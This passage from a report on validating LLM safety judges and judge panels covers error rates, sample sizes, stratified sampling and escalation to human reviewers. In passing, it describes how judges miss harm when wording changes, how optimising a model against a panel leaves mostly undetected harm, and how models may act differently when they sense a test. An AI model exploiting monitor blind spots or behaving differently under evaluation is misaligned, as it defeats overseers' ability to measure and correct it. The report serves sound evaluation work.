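Judges can also change their verdict when only the wording of a response changes. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that the share of harmful responses a safety judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when the responses in the same dataset were written in a different style. A judge validated on one style may therefore miss far more harm from a new model that writes differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that an apology at the start of a response could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

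Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested the effect of style by having a model rewrite each advice response in ten ways, for example more formally, more briefly or with the conclusion first. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions of the same response the same safety verdict 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent, with 85% agreement and an alpha of 0.65. As in the translation test, Command-A had high agreement (98%) but a low alpha (0.08).

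Some changes of verdict may have been correct. Two of the ten versions made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, and a cautious recommendation about a loan may be safer than an enthusiastic one. A fairer test of consistency would leave those two versions out, or ask people whether they would change their verdicts. But a judge that changes its verdict when the same conclusion moves from the end to the beginning is responding to something other than safety.

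People can also manipulate LLM judges, so a judge that agrees well with human raters on ordinary responses may still miss harmful text that someone is trying to get past it.

### How one judge can produce all of these results

An invented example shows how much the choice of responses can matter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful. Judges A and B each flag 450 of the harmful responses and 475 of the harmless ones, so both have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. They also share many errors, since B flags 380 of the 475 harmless responses that A flags, along with 430 of the 450 harmful ones. Three research teams check judge B against perfect human labels.

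| Responses that people label | B's accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Half harmful and half harmless, each half drawn at random | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| A random sample of all responses | 94.8% | 0.61 |
| Half harmful and half harmless, all flagged by judge A | 57.8% | 0.16 |

The first team would recommend the judge, the second would have doubts, and the third would conclude that it does about as well as chance, though all three figures are correct. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the first two samples, and kappa differs only because harm is rarer in the second. In the third sample, B's specificity falls to 0.20 because the harmless responses are all ones that a similar judge had misclassified.

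Selection can't explain all the published results, which also differ in judges, languages and harms. For the Japanese figures, for instance, people labelled responses whether or not a judge had flagged them, and the judge still missed about half of the unacceptable ones.

The rule for warnings may explain more of that result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are plainly harmful and another 50 give a warning followed by harmful help. A judge flags 48 of the first group, 10 of the second and nothing else. If the raters count both groups as harmful, the judge's sensitivity is 58%. If they accept any response with a warning, as the Cantonese rater did in one case, its sensitivity is 96% and it has 10 false alarms. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the stricter rule and counted partial help with disclaimers as harmful. Judges and raters who follow different rules for warnings will disagree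 however accurately the judge applies its own rule, and adding more judges with the same instructions won't reduce the disagreement.

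## When a judge panel can be validated for a safety evaluation

The same judge can pass one human check and fail another, so a developer has to decide, before running a check, what it must establish. Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the government bodies behind the two joint tests, leaves most of that decision open. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges, measuring their agreement and applying prediction-powered inference. But it doesn't say how many labels to collect or what error rate is acceptable, and it doesn't cover tests of a model's safeguards or of its propensity to behave in certain ways, both of which matter for safety.

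The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says evaluators need to check a judge's reliability on the specific task before relying on it. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026. The guide covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

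The evidence on judges and panels suggests seven conditions that a developer can test.

| Condition | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualified people agree on what counts as harm | Experts give the same output different labels | Experts label the same outputs independently, and the developer measures their agreement on the harmful ones |
| 2. The labelled sample matches the evaluation | The panel catches harm in English chats but not in Telugu or in records of an agent's actions | People label outputs from the evaluation itself, and the developer compares error rates by model, language and kind of prompt |
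| 3. The sample includes outputs that the panel passed | People review only flagged outputs, so they never see a miss | People label a random sample of passed outputs |
| 4. The developer has measured shared errors | All the judges miss the same outputs | The developer counts the harmful outputs that every judge passed |
| 5. The error bound is tight enough for the decision | Twenty correct verdicts serve as evidence for a claim that needs hundreds | The developer compares the upper limit on the miss rate with the highest rate the decision allows |
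| 6. The developer repeats the check after any change | A company updates one of the judges, or a new model writes in a different style | The panel judges the old labelled set again, and people label new outputs |
| 7. Nobody has optimised the tested model against the panel | The model's remaining harmful outputs are mostly ones the panel misses | People label outputs from before and after the optimisation |

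### Defining the harm and matching the sample

Disagreement among experts limits what later measurements can show. If two specialists disagree about 10% of the outputs that either of them calls harmful, a developer can't claim that the panel misses less than 1% of harmful outputs, because choosing one specialist's labels over the other's could change that figure by more than one percentage point.

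The definition also has to separate harm from other failures. In Seah and colleagues' tests with malicious instructions hidden in a file, an agent failed if it followed them or if it refused its harmless task. Suppose 40 of 50 failures are refusals and 10 are harmful acts. A judge that recognises only refusals would catch 80% of the failures but miss every harmful act. Measuring refusals and harmful acts separately, as the International Network recommends for any property with distinct parts, would reveal the problem.

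A sample can match the evaluation overall and still be too small for some of its parts. If 300 harmful outputs are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has 30. A panel that misses 5% of harmful outputs in one language still has a 21% chance of catching all 30. To test how well the panel's error rates carry over to a new model, the developer can leave out one model at a time and check whether the panel's error rates on the others predict its error rates on the one left out.

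### How many harmful outputs the check needs

If a panel misses a share p of harmful outputs, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a panel misses none of 300 harmful outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is therefore about 1%. The table gives the same bound for other results.

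| Harmful outputs in the sample | No misses | 1 miss | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A panel has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of meeting it. A panel that really misses 0.5% of harmful outputs has only a 22% chance of catching all 300, and one that misses 0.1% still fails about a quarter of the time. The outputs also have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of ten harmful answers are closer to ten cases than to 300.

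Because judges share errors, the developer can't validate the panel by testing each judge separately and multiplying their miss rates. The whole panel has to judge the same 300 outputs, and the developer has to count both the harmful outputs the panel misses and those every judge misses. A majority vote can miss harm that one judge flagged, but the flag is at least a sign of doubt.

### Finding enough rare harms

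If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, people have to label about 300,000 random outputs to find 300 harmful ones. With three raters who each take a minute per output, that is 15,000 hours of work.

At this harm rate, even a majority vote of three raters makes too many mistakes. If each rater wrongly marks 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, with independent errors, the majority vote labels about 89 harmless outputs as harmful, in addition to the 300 that really are. A perfect panel would then appear to miss 23% of the harmful outputs. Specialists would have to review every output labelled harmful before anyone used the set to measure misses.

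Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work by dividing outputs into groups, labelling a random sample from each and weighting the results by group size. Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority vote, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and that 1,000 of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful.

| Group | Outputs | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the panel | 10,890 | 900 |
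| Passed, with one judge objecting | 30,000 | 70 |
| Passed by all three judges | 959,110 | 30 |

Labelling about 3,600 flagged outputs would yield 300 harmful ones, but the panel caught all of those, so they provide no evidence about what it missed. Labelling 3,000 outputs from the second group would yield about seven harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of the 70 in that group. For the third group, 3,000 labels are too few. Even if people find no harm in that sample, the 95% upper bound on the group's harm rate is 0.1%, which allows about 957 harmful outputs, more than the panel caught. Lowering that limit to 100 would require labelling about 28,700 outputs and finding none harmful.

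Stratified sampling therefore requires far less labelling than a random sample of 300,000 outputs, but the strength of the claim it can support depends on the outputs that every judge passed. The method assumes that the sample from each group is random and that the developer knows the group sizes. The judges don't have to be accurate, but the method saves labels only if their votes, or some other signal, concentrate the harmful outputs in small groups.

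Developers can avoid searching for natural harmful outputs by seeding the test set. Specialists write harmful outputs, or obtain them from a model without safeguards, and the developer mixes them with ordinary ones. If the panel flags all of 300 seeded cases, its miss rate on such cases is below about 1%. This result carries over to natural harm only if the seeded cases are as hard to recognise as natural ones. Suppose 70% of natural harm is blatant and the panel catches all of it, while the other 30% is subtle and the panel misses three cases in ten. The panel then misses 9% of natural harm, but it would miss nothing in a seeded set of only blatant cases.

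Comparing the judges' scores on seeded cases with their scores on natural harmful outputs can show that the seeds are too easy, but the check is incomplete because the natural cases nobody has found may be the hardest. A developer can both seed enough cases of each serious kind of harm to bound how often the panel misses it, and sample outputs the panel passed to look for kinds of harm the specialists didn't think of.

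### When the panel or the tested model changes

Rerunning the panel on an old labelled set costs little and shows whether an update has changed its verdicts. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the judges' full logs and to record model versions, providers and settings. It warns that the same model can perform differently from one provider to another and that its answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Vij and colleagues also recommend testing how much a judge's results change with the model and with the wording and language of its prompt. If small changes alter many verdicts, the developer should expect an update to do the same.

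A developer can't tell from an old labelled set how the panel handles a new model's outputs, so those outputs need fresh labels. The 1% bound also holds only if the developer didn't use the 300 test cases to improve the panel's prompt.

Optimising the tested model against the panel is more damaging, because it changes which harmful outputs remain. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs in a test and the panel catches 95. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags, which eliminates 90 of the 95 outputs the panel caught but none of the five it missed. Ten harmful outputs remain, and the panel catches five of them. The model is safer, but the panel's sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 50%, even though the judges have not changed. A developer who still assumed 95% sensitivity would estimate that about five harmful outputs remained instead of ten.

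A developer may also optimise against the panel indirectly, by choosing the version of a model that gets the fewest flags or by training it against other judges that make the same mistakes. Human labels on outputs from before and after the optimisation would reveal any loss of sensitivity. The developer can also ask testers to search for harmful outputs that the panel passes.

### What different uses require

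Ranking models requires the least evidence about absolute error rates, but the panel's error rates have to be similar for all the models, or the ranking may be wrong. The rates may differ, for example, because judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family, a bias the UK AI Security Institute lists along with preferences for longer answers and particular styles. The developer therefore needs human labels for each model, especially for those that score close together.

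To estimate a harm rate, the developer needs the panel's sensitivity and specificity, or a random labelled sample for prediction-powered inference. A panel whose sensitivity is known to be about 70% gives a sounder estimate than one whose sensitivity is assumed to be 95%, because the formula Lee and colleagues apply can correct for known errors. When harm is rare, the precision of the specificity estimate matters most.

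When a panel screens outputs for human review, missed harm matters more than false alarms, because reviewers can correct false alarms. In the example with 1,000,000 outputs, reviewers would read about 12 flagged outputs for every harmful one, which may be acceptable. Lowering the threshold to a single judge's flag would catch another 70 harmful outputs but require 30,000 more reviews. People should still regularly label some of the outputs the panel passed, to check that the miss rate stays within the limit.

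Clearing a model for release is the most demanding use of a panel. Suppose the panel flags none of 100,000 test outputs. The 95% upper bound on the flag rate is then 0.003%, and if the panel's sensitivity is at least 50%, the harm rate is below 0.006%. If the 50% is itself a 95% bound, both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. A mediocre panel can therefore support a claim that the average harm rate is low. But this may be little evidence about the worst outcome, because the panel could catch every insult and still miss every working recipe for a toxin. Clearing a model requires all seven conditions, with a separate bound for each severe kind of harm.

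A safety evaluation also requires evidence that a panel can't provide. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. If they do, the evaluation would be misleading even if the panel graded every output correctly. Readers can check a panel-based claim in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, only if the card includes how many harmful outputs people labelled, how they found them and how many of them the panel missed.

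### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can also let the judges decide clear cases and send the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Each judge chooses the better of two texts. The program measures a judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with different examples of human choices to simulate a different annotator, and averaging the probabilities the judge gives. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

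The program then uses human-labelled pairs to set the lowest confidence at which it accepts a verdict. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it computes an upper bound on how often people would disagree with the accepted verdicts, and it stops before this bound exceeds the developer's limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. At one threshold the judge is confident enough about 200 pairs and wrong on 10 of them, so the error rate is 5% and the 90% upper bound is about 7.6%. At a lower threshold it is wrong on 27 of 300 pairs, so the error rate is 9%, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, and the program keeps the higher threshold. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough about a pair, the program passes the pair to a stronger one, and if no judge is confident enough, it gives no verdict.

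On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. The cascade of judges reached a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% guarantee. It gave verdicts on 63% of pairs, and two cheaper models supplied more than four fifths of those verdicts. GPT-4 alone, with its threshold set from the measured error rate without the upper bound, met the target in only 54% of splits. The method works with any judge, though the models tested here are old.

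The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs to be judged. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and judging responses from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it gave verdicts on slightly fewer pairs. This is some evidence that the method still works when the models change, but the test didn't cover new kinds of prompt or a model trained to exploit the judges.

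The guarantee would be almost worthless if applied directly to rare harms, because a judge that confidently passes everything would still meet a high agreement target. The developer would have to calibrate on harmful outputs alone and limit the share of them that the judge confidently passes. Showing that this share is below 1% again takes about 300 harmful outputs with no misses, so escalation doesn't reduce the number of cases needed.

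If reviewers see only the outputs on which judges disagree, they never see the harmful outputs that every judge passes. Auditing a small random sample of unanimous passes helps to measure the miss rate but catches few of the misses. For example, if all three judges pass 40 of 1,000 harmful outputs, reviewing a random 1% of unanimous passes would catch fewer than one of those 40 on average.

Checks against outside evidence can catch problems that every judge on the panel misses. The second check in Zhou and Lin's method can overturn an acceptance but not a rejection, so it can't let through more false claims than the panel alone. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent might be running code in isolation or inspecting what an agent did. Such a check isn't available when nobody can safely test whether the instructions in an output would work.

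### Unreliable labels and missing cases

Human labels can be unreliable too, but that is a reason to use better-qualified raters rather than to stop checking panels against human labels. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best judge with a single rubric did as well as, and sometimes better than, a small pilot group of nonexperts, at far lower cost. Nonexpert labels therefore shouldn't be treated as the truth. But showing that a judge outperforms nonexperts requires a better standard than their labels, and RAND used expert judgement.

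When the panel and the raters disagree, a specialist can review the output without knowing who gave which label. The specialist should also review a random sample of outputs on which the panel and raters agreed, since both may be wrong. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian models that assess the judges in the same analysis that answers the main research question. Such a model can estimate how lenient each human or machine grader is and include the uncertainty in those estimates in the final result, but it can't detect an error that all the graders share.

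The other objection is harder to answer. For the gravest harms, such as help with a chemical weapon, there may be no labelled cases, and producing them could itself be dangerous. Specialists can sometimes label less dangerous cases that depend on the same knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which the company Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST. Scale tested about 30 leading models and reported that their severity ratings for the questions differed significantly from those of experts. If the judges in a panel share this weakness, their record on everyday harms won't reveal it.

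Substitutes like these test part of the knowledge needed for judging, and it remains an assumption that a panel's accuracy on harmless chemistry carries over to real weapons. Small sets of expert-written cases also provide limited evidence. If a panel catches all ten cases in a set, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. For harms like these, a panel can be useful for screening, but the case for release has to rest on other evidence, such as specialists' tests of the model or controlled studies of how much it helps people without training.
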